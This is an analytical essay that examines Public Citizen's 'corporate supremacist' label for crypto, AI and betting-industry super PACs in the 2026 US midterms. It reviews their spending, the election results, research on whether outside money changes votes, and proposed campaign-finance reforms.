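MAGA Inc. most clearly falls outside the category, since it takes money from pipeline, health and tobacco companies as well as crypto and exists to support Trump and the candidates he endorses. The Digital Freedom Fund promotes crypto, but it doesn't fit either because the Winklevoss twins set it up to help only Republicans.

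Fellowship PAC is harder to classify. If its main donor, Cantor Fitzgerald, counts as a finance company, the PAC doesn't meet the funding criterion. If Cantor counts as a crypto company, the case for excluding the PAC depends on Claypool's "Republican" label, but the PAC also supported a Democrat in a primary. White (2026) describes it as one of several new crypto committees that apparently formed out of frustration with Fairshake's 2024 strategy, which makes the label more plausible. But Claypool also calls the PAC "crypto-prioritizing," so he could have included it without broadening his definition much.

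Claypool relies on public statements from his three core groups to identify their aims. Josh Vlasto said Fairshake wanted "pro-crypto voices" heard in key races. Leading the Future says on its website that it finds and supports pro-AI candidates. A spokesperson for Win for America said its backers wanted politicians who would regulate thoughtfully and let legal betting keep producing tax revenue and jobs. Claypool writes that such statements make it explicit that the groups prioritize corporate self-interest. The statements do make the policy aims explicit, but none of them mentions the parties, so the claim that the groups put industry before party depends on where the money went.

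By that measure, Fairshake fits the definition less well than it did in 2024. White (2026) found in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that crypto super PACs had spent $125.5 million helping Republicans and $45 million helping Democrats by November 3. Fairshake and its affiliates accounted for $154.5 million of the industry's spending (White, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026). Even if all the money that helped Democrats came from them, at least 70% of their spending must have helped Republicans.

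The change is clearest in general elections. In 2024 the industry spent about $10 million each to help two Democratic Senate candidates, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. In 2026 it spent no more than about $1 million on any Democrat in a general election, and the largest sums went to three incumbents who were likely to win anyway. It was still active in Democratic primaries, but a Republican senator who opposed crypto had little reason to fear that Fairshake would spend money to elect a Democrat instead.

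The definition is also hard to apply to Public First, a network that Anthropic helps fund. It has a super PAC for each party and focuses solely on AI policy, but it is unclear whether the regulation it wants would advance the AI industry's interests. Claypool doesn't call it "corporate supremacist."

### A third of the money

Crypto, AI, Big Tech and betting companies gave the three core groups $175 million, which is 60% of the $294 million those companies gave in all and 34% of the $517 million in corporate spending. Adding the Andreessen Horowitz gift to Fairshake that Claypool seems to have missed would raise the 34% share to about 37%.

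Public Citizen's headlines suggest a much larger share. The subtitle on the report's cover describes a "$500 Million Surge of Spending on Super PACs Prioritizing Corporate Interests," roughly three times what such super PACs received. The web version is titled *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026). Claypool's tables don't support either wording. About $62 million of the four sectors' money went to MAGA Inc., for example, and much of the rest of the $517 million came from other industries and went to committees he doesn't name.

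These super PACs also account for little of the increase over 2024. Coinbase, Ripple and Jump Crypto gave Fairshake $163.5 million in that cycle, about 35% of all the company money Claypool counted. The three groups' $175 million in 2026 is only $11.5 million more, while company gifts overall rose by $56 million. The 2026 figure covers just 15 months, so the groups' final increase may be larger. They account for much more of the $333 million increase since the 2022 cycle, which predated Fairshake. Their share is about half if no similar committee received company money in that cycle.

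### Where the term came from

Public Citizen used plainer categories for years. Its study of the 2014 elections (Public Citizen, 2015) identified outside groups that supported a single candidate and others that were "party-aligned," meaning that former party or congressional staff had often founded them. These two types accounted for 45% of spending by unregulated groups. Groups outside both categories therefore spent most of the money that year, so serving an industry or a cause instead of a party was not new in 2026. The contrast with "most super PACs" may still hold if Public Citizen is counting committees instead of dollars.

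In May 2024, Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* listed the largest super PACs of that cycle and what each supported. The entry for Fairshake was "Crypto sector interests." The same table described the United Democracy Project, the super PAC of the pro-Israel lobbying group American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), in similarly neutral terms. In August, Public Citizen was still calling Fairshake "non-partisan," in a passage that White quoted at the time.

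Claypool used stronger language that month on NPR, telling Leila Fadel that Fairshake's money would "loom over the election like a corporate Death Star." He said the industry's message to politicians was that it would help those who advanced its policies and try to end the careers of those who didn't (Fadel, 2024, *Crypto companies poured over $119 million toward influencing federal elections*). Two years later, Reuters repeated the Death Star comparison and added that Public Citizen had said the super PAC could "annihilate individual candidates."

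The phrase "corporate supremacist" predates super PACs' rise to prominence. Ralph Nader, Public Citizen's founder, used it in his autumn 2010 column *Road to Corporate Serfdom*, where he complained that the Democrats had failed to direct voters' anger at "the corporate supremacists." He wrote about "mega-corporate supremacy" in another column, *The Corporate Supreme Court*, and used "corporate supremacists" again in a 2023 piece for Common Dreams. Nader meant big business and its allies in general, while Claypool means a particular kind of election committee. Claypool doesn't say where he got the term, so he may have taken it from Nader or just shared his vocabulary.

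Public Citizen didn't use the label "corporate supremacist" consistently after the June report. The label isn't in the title or subtitle of the group's August update, *Corporate Money in the 2026 Midterms Surges to $650 Million*, and Weissman made much the same argument in October without it.

Some news outlets used the label, generally attributing it to Public Citizen. Common Dreams' *'A Disaster for Democracy'* (2026) put it in quotation marks on the day the report came out, and Sledge did the same in The Intercept in October. Bitcoin Magazine's *Crypto Firms Lead $517 Million Corporate Surge Into 2026 Midterms* (2026) introduced it with the words "a category the report calls" and did not dispute it. Reuters reported Public Citizen's figures at length but did not use the label.

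### Rewards and threats

Claypool's most serious claim is that industries use these super PACs "to discipline sitting lawmakers and candidates." White also thinks much of the super PACs' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them.

On NPR, Claypool gave examples from the 2024 primaries. The crypto industry had spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California and millions more against Jamaal Bowman in New York, both Democrats, and millions to support Jim Justice, a Republican, in West Virginia. He said the strategy had already led lawmakers to soften their positions, but he didn't name any in the interview. Sherrod Brown is the best-known possible case. His campaign manager told Reuters that Brown recognized crypto as part of the American economy and was keeping an open mind. The campaign might have said this whether Brown had given in to pressure or had changed his mind.

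The pattern of spending in 2026 fits Claypool's account. By November 3, crypto and AI super PACs had spent $249.5 million across 171 contests, according to White's election guide. They spent $105.6 million of that on three races: the Ohio and Nebraska Senate races and the New York primary in which Alex Bores was running. They spent another $43.9 million on 105 contests that were never in real doubt. Crypto committees put about $150,000 into each of 26 seats.

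White interprets the spending on safe seats as a way to buy or reward loyalty. If so, friendly members of Congress get a modest benefit, while critics risk a multimillion-dollar campaign against them. This interpretation explains how the incentive works, but not how many votes in Congress the spending changed.

### What the ads talk about

Weissman says these super PACs run ads about border security, infrastructure, accusations of fraud and "almost anything but the true agenda of the spending businesses." He argues that they don't even discuss the issues their corporate backers care about. Reporting from several 2026 primaries mostly supports him.

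In Illinois, Fairshake's ads didn't mention cryptocurrency, as Axios' *Crypto industry quietly powers negative campaign ads in Illinois* (2026) reported in early March. One linked Juliana Stratton, the Senate candidate, to Mike Madigan, a former speaker of the state House who had been convicted of corruption. In the Washington Examiner's *Crypto cash floods Illinois Senate race as super PACs escalate attacks*, White said that none of the ads she had seen even alluded to crypto. Fairshake gets nearly all its money from three companies, but The Intercept (2026) found that in House primaries in the state, it called one progressive a "corporate pawn" and spent millions to call another a tax cheat.

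In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican affiliate spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a candidate for the US House. The ad praised him as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" but did not mention AI (Texas Public Radio, 2026). The closest it came was saying that he supported investing in technology in Texas to "defeat China." The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked groups on both sides of the regulation debate ran ads that did not mention AI. Online betting companies did something similar in Pennsylvania, where their group praised a state senator for supporting deportations.

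Weissman's claim is a little too absolute. Ads and fliers in Illinois did refer to the sponsors' industries, though "only occasionally," according to Fortune (2026). Most promised to fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies, an approach that AIPAC also uses. Leading the Future's affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, openly promotes AI's economic benefits to voters, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). But the network usually doesn't discuss AI in the ads it runs for candidates.

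Claypool makes a criticism that is related to Weissman's but distinct. He told Reuters that corporate money leaves less room for "what people really care about," and complained that Congress spends too much time on crypto while people want cheaper groceries. Yet the ads are mostly about subjects that voters already care about, such as Trump, immigration and corruption. If the money crowds out other issues, it is more likely to do so in Congress than on television, because lawmakers decide which bills get their time.

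### Is "supremacist" a fair word?

A committee meets Claypool's definition of "corporate supremacist" if it puts an industry's policy goals ahead of which party wins. Many people would consider that no worse than caring only about which party wins. Most readers know "supremacist" from "white supremacist," a person who believes one race is superior to others and should rule over them, but Claypool's definition requires no such belief.

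In his conclusion, Claypool makes the stronger claim that corporations want officials to put private profit above voters and the public interest. That claim fits the word "supremacist" better, but the four tests don't measure it. A super PAC could spend in both parties' primaries to promote a policy that most voters like, or stick to one party and promote a policy that would hurt them. Showing that Fairshake puts crypto ahead of party doesn't show that its policies are bad for the public. That would take a separate argument about crypto regulation, which Claypool doesn't try to make.

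"Industry super PAC" would describe the same committees without the accusation. Public Citizen's press release calls them "industry-prioritizing," and Claypool uses "sector-focused" in his key findings. The Nation, which is critical of the industry, calls Fairshake "crypto firm–funded." None of these phrases conveys the two-party strategy, so a writer would have to explain it separately. "Corporate supremacist" doesn't convey it without a definition either.

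The charged term "corporate supremacist" is useful to a campaigning group because people notice it. But readers who already distrust Public Citizen may take it as a reason to dismiss the report's figures, most of which are sound.

### Unions, AIPAC and older industries

Fadel challenged Claypool in 2024 by asking, "So aren't they just doing American politics?" She mentioned drug companies and insurers, which also pay for influence on the issues that affect them. Unions do too, and most of their support goes to Democrats, though some also back Republicans who side with them on labor questions. AIPAC is even closer to Claypool's definition because it works in both parties for a single cause. Sledge writes that people had expected the AI super PACs to be its successor.

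The three core groups are unusual because their money comes from companies, and because companies in one industry pooled it to work in both parties. Dependence on a few donors is also common among other super PACs. In October, Public Citizen's *Majority of Super PACs in 2026 Election Cycle* (2026) reported that most super PACs, including more than 100 that had raised at least $1 million, each relied on a single wealthy donor.

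Claypool replied to Fadel that this was "part of the core of the *Citizens United* problem," and that crypto's approach differed from other corporations' because it didn't set out to elect one party. Claypool partly concedes her point by citing the ruling, since it applies to every company. Crypto's approach does differ in this way from that of most earlier corporate donors, but not from AIPAC's.

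Public Citizen gives a better reply in its other writing, where it argues that companies are a different kind of donor. Weissman (2012), in *Let the People Speak*, objected to giving for-profit corporations the same free-speech protection as "real, living human beings." A union isn't a human being either, so this doesn't fully answer the comparison with unions. The difference in resources is a stronger argument. Weissman wrote in October that a trillion-dollar company could easily spend $200 million or $300 million on a national election, which no union could do regularly.

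Supporters of the new super PACs told Reuters that the spending gives emerging industries a voice that other business interests have long had. Older industries did have that voice, through the US Chamber of Commerce, large lobbying operations and political donations. Seven of the 20 largest corporate donors in the decade after *Citizens United* were fossil fuel companies, according to Common Dreams (2020). In the 2024 cycle, Koch Industries supplied most of the nearly $26 million that Americans for Prosperity Action, a conservative hybrid PAC, had received by August.

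Older industries didn't spend on elections at this scale. Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024) found that the Senate Leadership Fund, which supports Republican Senate candidates, took nearly $119 million from companies in many industries over 14 years. Crypto companies alone gave $189 million in 15 months, more than the Chamber spent on elections in the decade after *Citizens United*. Claypool said in a Public Citizen statement (2024) that the crypto industry was "shattering a longstanding norm," and the figures for disclosed election money support his claim. The comparison is less certain for overall influence, because these totals leave out the older industries' lobbying and undisclosed gifts.

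## Later totals and the election results

Public Citizen updated its count twice before the election. Companies had given $646 million by June 30 and $737 million by October, four times what they gave in the 2022 midterms. Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. In close races, many of the candidates backed by the crypto and AI super PACs lost.

### The August and October counts

The amounts below are in millions of dollars. "Four sectors" means crypto, AI, Big Tech and online betting.

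| Published | Gifts through | Total | Four sectors | All other industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | March 31 | 517 | 294 (57%) | 223 |
| August 27 | June 30 | 646 | 344 (53%) | 302 |
| October 29 | October 14 at the latest | 737 | 391 (53%) | 346 |

The October count can't include contributions made after October 14, the last day covered by the regular pre-election reports. If Public Citizen used only quarterly reports, the count ends on September 30. The total for the whole cycle will be higher.

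Public Citizen's comparisons based on these totals are correct. Its August press release, *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections*, put the total 40% above that of the 2024 cycle. Its later *Corporations Pour Record-Smashing $737 Million Into 2026 Midterms* (2026) put the total 60% above 2024's and said the 2026 cycle accounted for 40% of the $1.8 billion that companies had given since *Citizens United*. The headline of Common Dreams' *Before Citizens United, Corporations Spent $12.8 Million on 2010 Elections* (2026) wrongly places that spending before the ruling, since companies could not give to super PACs until after it.

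Companies gave surprisingly steadily, given that ten donors accounted for half of the first total. They averaged about $35 million a month through March 2026 and about the same through October. They gave faster in the second quarter, at $43 million a month, and more slowly after that.

The later totals also show that 2026 was a record. In March the lead over 2024 might have been as small as 2%, if both cycles' totals were missing Andreessen Horowitz's gifts to Fairshake. With both totals corrected in the same way, the October total is about 44% above the 2024 total. It is still almost 30% above without the money that betting companies gave Win for America, most of which went to state races.

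### Who gave the new money

Companies added $129 million in the second quarter of 2026. The committees that gained the most were Win for America, MAGA Inc. and Americans for Prosperity's super PAC, part of the conservative network the Koch brothers built. Public Citizen's August update put Koch's own gifts at $20 million. Betting companies' total rose from $45.6 million to $76 million, and cannabis companies gave $11.5 million.

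Claypool's total for AI and Big Tech rose only from $60 million to $62 million in a quarter when AI groups were fighting an expensive primary in New York. It changed little because Andreessen Horowitz had paid both of its installments to Leading the Future by March, and the count excludes money from the Brockmans and Anthropic.

If the $344 million covers the same four sectors as before, crypto companies had given about $206 million by June 30, some $17 million more than in March.

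*Corporate Political Spending Hits $737 Million in 2026 Midterms* (2026), a press release carried by Common Dreams, reports that the four sectors added another $47 million by October, for a total of $391 million. Betting companies probably supplied little of that. Adkins and Scribner put betting companies' net gifts to Win for America at about $81 million by the end of September, only slightly more than all betting companies' gifts through June. Most of the $47 million must therefore have come from crypto or tech companies.

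Companies outside the four sectors provided $123 million of the $220 million in growth after March, more than half. In the June report, their total was only about three-quarters of the roughly $290 million that companies outside crypto gave in the 2024 cycle. By October it had reached $346 million, about 19% more than the 2024 figure, or 12% more after inflation, even though 2024 was a presidential election year and 2026 was a midterm.

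Little of that extra money went to MAGA Inc., the president's committee. It had received 19% of the October total, or about $140 million, so companies of all kinds had given it only about $20 million since March. Weissman's worry that ordinary companies would lose their reluctance to fund elections therefore has more support than it did in June. But some of these donors were never reluctant. Koch, for example, was already a large donor in 2024.

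### The betting companies' final bill

The most complete count since the election covers only online sportsbooks. Legum searched federal records and those of all 50 states and found that the sportsbooks had spent at least $136 million on state elections, supporting or opposing 948 candidates in 36 states and promoting one ballot initiative. A little over $80 million of that went first to Win for America, so a count of gifts to federal committees would miss about $55 million.

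DraftKings and FanDuel had each given Win for America $19.5 million by March, but by the end of September DraftKings had given $39.2 million and FanDuel $27 million. The British company bet365 had joined with $8 million, and Fanatics had given $6.5 million.

The candidates included people running for governor, attorney general and school superintendent. Spread evenly, $136 million would come to at most about $143,000 per candidate. That would be modest in a US Senate race, but it is about a quarter of the roughly $550,000 that one candidate raised in total in the Pennsylvania state senate primary Legum studied.

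### The New York primary

The AI groups spent the most on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The Manhattan district votes heavily Democratic, so the primary effectively chose its next member of Congress. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future's network attacked him, and the rival network, Public First, supported him.

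Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. By Citation Needed's figures, Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million attacking him. If both counts are right, the network asking for stricter AI rules spent about $13 million supporting him, more than the network opposing such rules spent against him.

Voters learned little about that dispute from the advertising. Before the vote, the Brennan Center found that both sides' ads discussed immigration, health care and other prominent issues but not AI. The center described Think Big, the Leading the Future affiliate that ran ads in the race, as funded by OpenAI, but OpenAI says it gave nothing.

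With AI money on both sides, neither result would have been a simple win or loss for the industry. But the race showed politicians that sponsoring an AI bill might attract millions of dollars in support as well as millions in hostile advertising. Until 2026, crypto's critics had faced only the hostile advertising.

### Ohio and Illinois

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat two years after the crypto industry helped defeat him. Crypto super PACs spent about $64 million on the race, more than a third of their 2026 total, compared with $40 million on his 2024 race. About $40 million of the 2026 money went to supporting Brown's Republican opponent, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. The rest presumably paid for attacks on Brown.

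The industry had therefore spent about $104 million on Brown's two races. It won in 2024 and lost in 2026, when it spent 60% more. National politics fits the two results better than the money does. Trump carried Ohio comfortably in 2024, while in 2026 the Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to the Associated Press count in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). These included a seat in Kansas, where no Democrat had won a Senate race since 1932. The spending could still have cost Brown some votes, but not enough to defeat him in such a strong year for Democrats.

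Illinois was a better test of the industry's power, because the money went into a primary in March, long before the Democratic wave. Fairshake's network spent $10 million against Juliana Stratton, which White calls its largest expenditure in any Democratic primary. The money went entirely to attacking her, but she won by nearly eight points.

White counts that attack in the $45 million of crypto spending that "helped Democrats," since harming one Democrat in a primary helps another. Attacks make up $13.9 million of that total. Crypto super PACs spent $31.1 million supporting Democrats and $83.9 million supporting Republicans.

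### How many of the close races did they lose?

By the morning after the election, news organizations had called twelve of the competitive general election races in which crypto and AI super PACs had spent money. The super PACs' side had lost nine of them. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. In a longer analysis nine days later, White again found that most of the money in competitive races had backed losing candidates.

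Measured in dollars, that finding depends on Ohio. If all $64 million spent there supported Brown's opponent or opposed Brown, the super PACs spent only about $10.5 million on the losing side of the other eleven races and $28.3 million on the winning side. They lost eight of those eleven races but spent less on the ones they lost. The very large mistake in Ohio and a bad night for Republicans explain most of the total.

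The crypto industry's tilt toward Republicans was badly timed for a year when Democrats did well. Backing crypto-friendly Democrats in close Senate races, as Fairshake did in 2024, would have hedged against this result.

### AI groups after the primaries

The AI networks reduced their spending after the spring. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's network had spent modestly on the general election, and mostly in safe seats. AI super PACs had spent $79 million by Election Day, 5% of which would be about $4 million.

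Sledge attributes the retreat to a public backlash against data centers and AI's threat to jobs. Claypool told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." This is plausible, but the ads hardly ever mentioned AI, so voters' dislike of AI would have hurt only if they learned who was paying for the ads. A network that wants allies in both parties also has other reasons to avoid races that decide control of Congress. Helping the losing side would antagonize the new majority, and primaries in safe districts offer nearly the same access with less of that risk.

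Leading the Future backed the losing side in South Carolina's Senate race. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published by the newsletter Transformer, called it the only competitive race the group had entered. Hashim concluded that the AI industry's super PACs had failed and the pro-safety ones had "won big." Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts," as quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

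The first half of Hashim's judgment rests on a single competitive general-election race. Stan adds that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. But White found that the crypto and AI groups won every race they were always going to win, and many of the AI groups' candidates ran in safe seats. Stan's claim is hard to reconcile with this unless it excludes the safe Republican seats.

The second half may reflect the Democratic wave more than voters' views on AI safety. Subtracting Leading the Future's spending from White's totals leaves roughly $42 million from other AI groups, mainly Public First's network. About three-quarters of that helped Democrats. A group that favored Democrats by that much would probably have done well in November whatever its position on AI.

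After the election, Weissman said that AI and Big Tech companies had invested "overwhelmingly on the Republican side," according to Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*. But in White's count of AI super PACs, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Weissman also mentioned Elon Musk, whose spending he thought might have reached half a billion dollars, and he may have been counting gifts to committees such as MAGA Inc. If so, his description could be right for tech money as a whole, but it is wrong for the super PACs that the AI industry set up.

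### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can have an excellent win record without changing the result of any race. White counted 171 contests in which crypto and AI super PACs spent money, and sorted them mainly by the ratings of the Cook Political Report, which forecasts elections.

| Type of contest | Contests | Spending, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for the candidate they backed | 105 | $43.9 |
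| Likely win for the candidate they backed | 20 | $25.0 |
| Competitive | 44 | $179.9 |
| Underdog | 2 | $0.7 |

If the super PACs had won every safe and likely contest and lost all the others, they could still have reported winning 125 of 171, or 73%. Measured by dollars, their success rate would have been 28%, because the other 72% of their money would have gone to competitive races that they lost.

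Crypto groups can also improve their win rate at little cost. They spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats, or less than $4 million in all. If all 26 candidates won, the industry could add those victories to its record for about 6% of what it spent in Ohio. The industry's median spending per seat fell from $817,000 in 2024 to $367,000 in 2026.

The major networks almost entirely avoided long-shot candidates. The only one backed by crypto money was John Deaton, a Republican running for the Senate in Massachusetts who had lost to Elizabeth Warren by nearly 20 points two years earlier. That money, about $700,000, came from a super PAC that exists only to support him.

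Public Citizen has also used win rates. In August 2024 it said that the crypto industry had got the result it wanted in 36 of 42 primaries (86%), which The Washington Times (2024) reported as a sign that the spending was working. But nobody can tell how much the spending helped without knowing how many of the 36 candidates were already ahead. Critics of corporate spending and industry lobbyists both have reason to quote such a figure, because it makes the super PACs look powerful.

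Candidates backed by the super PACs lost eight of eleven close races outside Ohio, but this doesn't prove that the advertising failed, since they might have lost by more without it. Measuring the effect of the money requires knowing how the races would have gone if the super PACs had stayed out.

### Does outside spending change votes?

Researchers have tried to answer that by running experiments and studying changes in the law. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left similar ones alone. Its best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in a general election was zero. Most voters choose by party, and a mailer or a visit late in the campaign seldom changes that. Persuasion worked better in elections where party labels don't help voters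 choose, such as primaries.

Most of those experiments tested personal contact and mail, while super PACs spend heavily on television, so the result doesn't apply to them exactly. It does fit how the crypto and AI industries have behaved. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, and many voters know little about them, so a few million dollars of advertising is more likely to matter there than in a November Senate race. That spending still doesn't guarantee a win, as Fairshake found with Stratton.

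A second study, *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016), directly examined the effect of letting companies spend. Before *Citizens United*, some states banned companies and unions from spending independently on state elections, and others allowed it. The study compared the two groups before and after the ruling. It found that where the ruling lifted a ban, Republicans' chance of winning a state House seat rose by about four percentage points. Because the ruling freed unions as well as companies, the estimate shows the net effect of both.

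Four points is a real effect, and the betting companies spent part of their $136 million on state legislative races. But it is an average over many elections, and it measures help for one party. A betting company that supports candidates from both parties to keep its taxes low might change fewer election results and still get what it wants.

Together, the two studies make it unlikely that crypto money decided the Ohio race in either year. Voters knew Brown well after his three terms in the Senate, and nearly all of them had a party preference to guide their vote.

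### Does it change how lawmakers act?

Spending can influence lawmakers without changing an election result. White told the New York Times that the spending was "less about any single candidate and more about sending a message" to other politicians, as quoted in Gadget Review. If the message works, it will affect even politicians in races where the industry spends nothing, so its effect will be very hard to measure.

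The three Democrats who got the most help from crypto groups in general elections, about $1 million each, were Janelle Bynum of Oregon, Steven Horsford of Nevada and Derek Tran of California. All three had already voted for the industry's two priority bills. Since the votes came first, the money can't have bought them in any simple sense, though the members may have voted expecting it. The money could also encourage them to vote the same way next time. It is equally plausible that the industry, like most donors, supports people who agree with it.

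Reuters reported that Brown took a quieter tone on crypto in 2026. This is the best evidence that the threat works, but it is limited. If he did soften his position to avoid another attack, the industry still spent $64 million against him. Other critics might conclude that they have little to gain from toning down their criticism.

Hashim expects the election to reduce lawmakers' fear of the AI industry's super PACs. He thinks Congress will probably pass an AI bill in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models and overrides fewer state laws than earlier proposals would have. Such a law would be nearly the opposite of what Leading the Future's donors wanted. It would still need President Trump's signature. Weissman also sees an opening for regulation, but says that where it leads is "very much up for grabs."

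A tougher law wouldn't prove that the super PACs had failed, because the new Congress has other reasons to act. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology, but Hashim argues that AI didn't decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Still, more than 30 measures to restrict data centers passed, so members of Congress have evidence of what voters think about at least one part of the industry.

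The crypto industry can also try again in 2028. Its super PACs spent about $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had collected, so they could have as much as $90 million left before other expenses. That is more than twice what they spent against Brown the first time.

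## The report's proposed reforms and the free-speech objection

Claypool ends by asking Congress for two laws and a constitutional amendment. The Abolish Super PACs Act would cap donations to super PACs, the DISCLOSE Act would reveal more donors, and the amendment would overturn *Citizens United*. Public Citizen lists the three in one sentence and doesn't say how much of the $517 million each would have stopped. The cap would have stopped nearly all of it, but courts would probably strike it down under current precedent. The DISCLOSE Act is more likely to survive in court but wouldn't have stopped any of the spending.

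### A $5,000 cap on gifts to super PACs

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Summer Lee launched the Abolish Super PACs Act in the Senate on May 20, 2026, a year after Lee introduced a House version. Free Speech For People (2026), a nonprofit whose model legislation the bill builds on, describes a $5,000 annual limit on contributions to super PACs. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Summer Lee, *Rep. Summer Lee, Sen. Bernie Sanders Unveil Bill to Abolish Super PACs* (2026), mentions only individual donors. But The Real News Network's *Sanders, Lee move to rein in super PACs amid growing billionaire grip* reported that the cap also covers corporations, which fits the bill's stated purpose of limiting contributions to super PACs in general.

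The limit would drastically reduce giving by the largest donors. Claypool's table of the top ten donors from the crypto, tech and betting industries has 29 entries, each showing what one donor gave to one recipient. If each donor had given $5,000 to each of its listed recipients in 2025 and again in 2026, the total would have been about $290,000 instead of $262 million. The Brockmans' personal gifts would have fallen from $50 million to a few tens of thousands of dollars.

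Companies could still buy election advertisements themselves, because *Citizens United* protects their right to do so. Some would, but their names would be on the ads, and such exposure probably kept most companies out of elections before 2024. Others could give to nonprofits that buy ads directly. The betting companies could move Win for America's money to state committees, where they already spend tens of millions.

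In the 2010 SpeechNow case, a federal appeals court struck down a $5,000 limit identical to the proposed cap. In *Abolish Super PACs Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Lee argue that Congress never intended to create super PACs and should close a loophole that judges opened. They are right about the history, but Congress can't overrule a constitutional decision with an ordinary law. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on gifts to super PACs, and the sponsors would need it to decide that the appeals court was wrong.

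A case from Maine could give it the opportunity. Nearly 75% of the state's voters approved a similar cap in November 2024, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al. and Equal Citizens*. The law let individuals and organizations give each committee at most $5,000 a year for independent spending on state and local candidates. Two Maine PACs sued, with support from the US Chamber of Commerce. In July 2025 a federal judge permanently blocked the law, holding that *Citizens United* "forecloses" such limits (Palanza, 2025, *Federal Judge Blocks Maine’s New Limits on Super PAC Contributions*). An appeals court in Boston heard the case on July 29, 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*) and has apparently not ruled yet.

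The law's defenders distinguish spending money from giving it. Equal Citizens (2025), a reform group in the case, quotes *Citizens United*, in which the Supreme Court called contribution limits an accepted way to prevent the exchange of money for favors. A senator could promise a company a vote in return for $5 million to a friendly super PAC, and the promise would be corrupt even if the super PAC then spent every dollar independently. This is a good argument, and accepting it doesn't require overturning *Citizens United*.

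But several appeals courts have followed the SpeechNow reasoning. Lessig and Equal Citizens (2026) respond in *If not now, when?* by citing *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation and that other courts followed for decades. The comparison shows that many courts can be wrong together, but not that they are wrong about super PACs. The Supreme Court's June ruling for political parties doesn't suggest that the Court wants stricter limits, though it left the limits on individuals' and PACs' contributions in place, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) noted.

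The bill had 17 cosponsors in the House at its launch. The Senate sent its version to the Rules Committee the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4602* (2026), and neither chamber appears to have voted on it. The bill expires with the current Congress in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Common Dreams' *Money Out of Politics* (2026), an opinion piece from December 3, urged the new Congress to begin by outlawing super PACs. Democrats will control the agenda, but under the Senate's usual rules most bills need 60 votes, more than they are likely to have. President Trump would also have to sign a law that cut off large gifts to MAGA Inc., unless two-thirds of both houses overrode a veto.

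### Disclosure without limits

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026) would let companies keep giving as much as they like. It would apply to companies, unions, most nonprofits and super PACs that spend more than $10,000 on federal campaigns in a two-year cycle. They would have to file a report within 24 hours naming everyone who had paid them $10,000 or more, and file again each time they spent another $10,000.

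Passing money to another group for election spending counts as spending too. Under this rule, the American Action Network would have had to name its own large donors when it gave $24 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund. A private company that gave to a super PAC would have to identify the people who own or control it, which would reveal who was behind the donors that Claypool could only label "Unknown / Private." The 24-hour rule would also speed up disclosure late in a campaign, so the public could learn of a gift made on October 15 before Election Day if the super PAC was still spending.

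The bill treats membership dues as payments, so it could apply to the US Chamber of Commerce. If the Chamber paid for campaign ads from its general funds, it would have to name every member that had paid at least $10,000. It could avoid this by setting up a separate account for election money and naming only those who paid into it. Either way, the public would learn more about which companies fund the Chamber's election work.

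The bill would leave some of the hidden money undisclosed. A donor can remain unnamed if it forbids in writing the use of its gift for campaigns and the recipient keeps the money in a separate account. Anthropic says its $40 million for Public First Action carries such a restriction, so the exemption might cover it. The bill's main reporting rules concern only federal candidates, so they would not apply to Meta's $65 million for state super PACs.

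Disclosure rules and spending limits raise different constitutional questions, so a person can believe that companies have a right to spend without limit and also that voters have a right to know who is paying. Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* voted to uphold disclosure rules. The majority relied on disclosure, reasoning that shareholders and voters could use the information to hold companies and politicians to account. The DISCLOSE Act quotes the majority's description of disclosure as "a less restrictive alternative to more comprehensive regulations of speech."

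Opponents worry that publishing donors' names will expose the donors to harassment. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. The bill's sponsors answer that the case didn't involve elections. The bill also exempts donors who can show a specific risk of serious threats or reprisals, but not those who merely expect criticism. The Maine judge struck down that state's disclosure rule along with its cap, so courts won't necessarily uphold such rules. But Maine's rule covered every contributor, and a law that covers only those who give $10,000 or more should be easier to defend.

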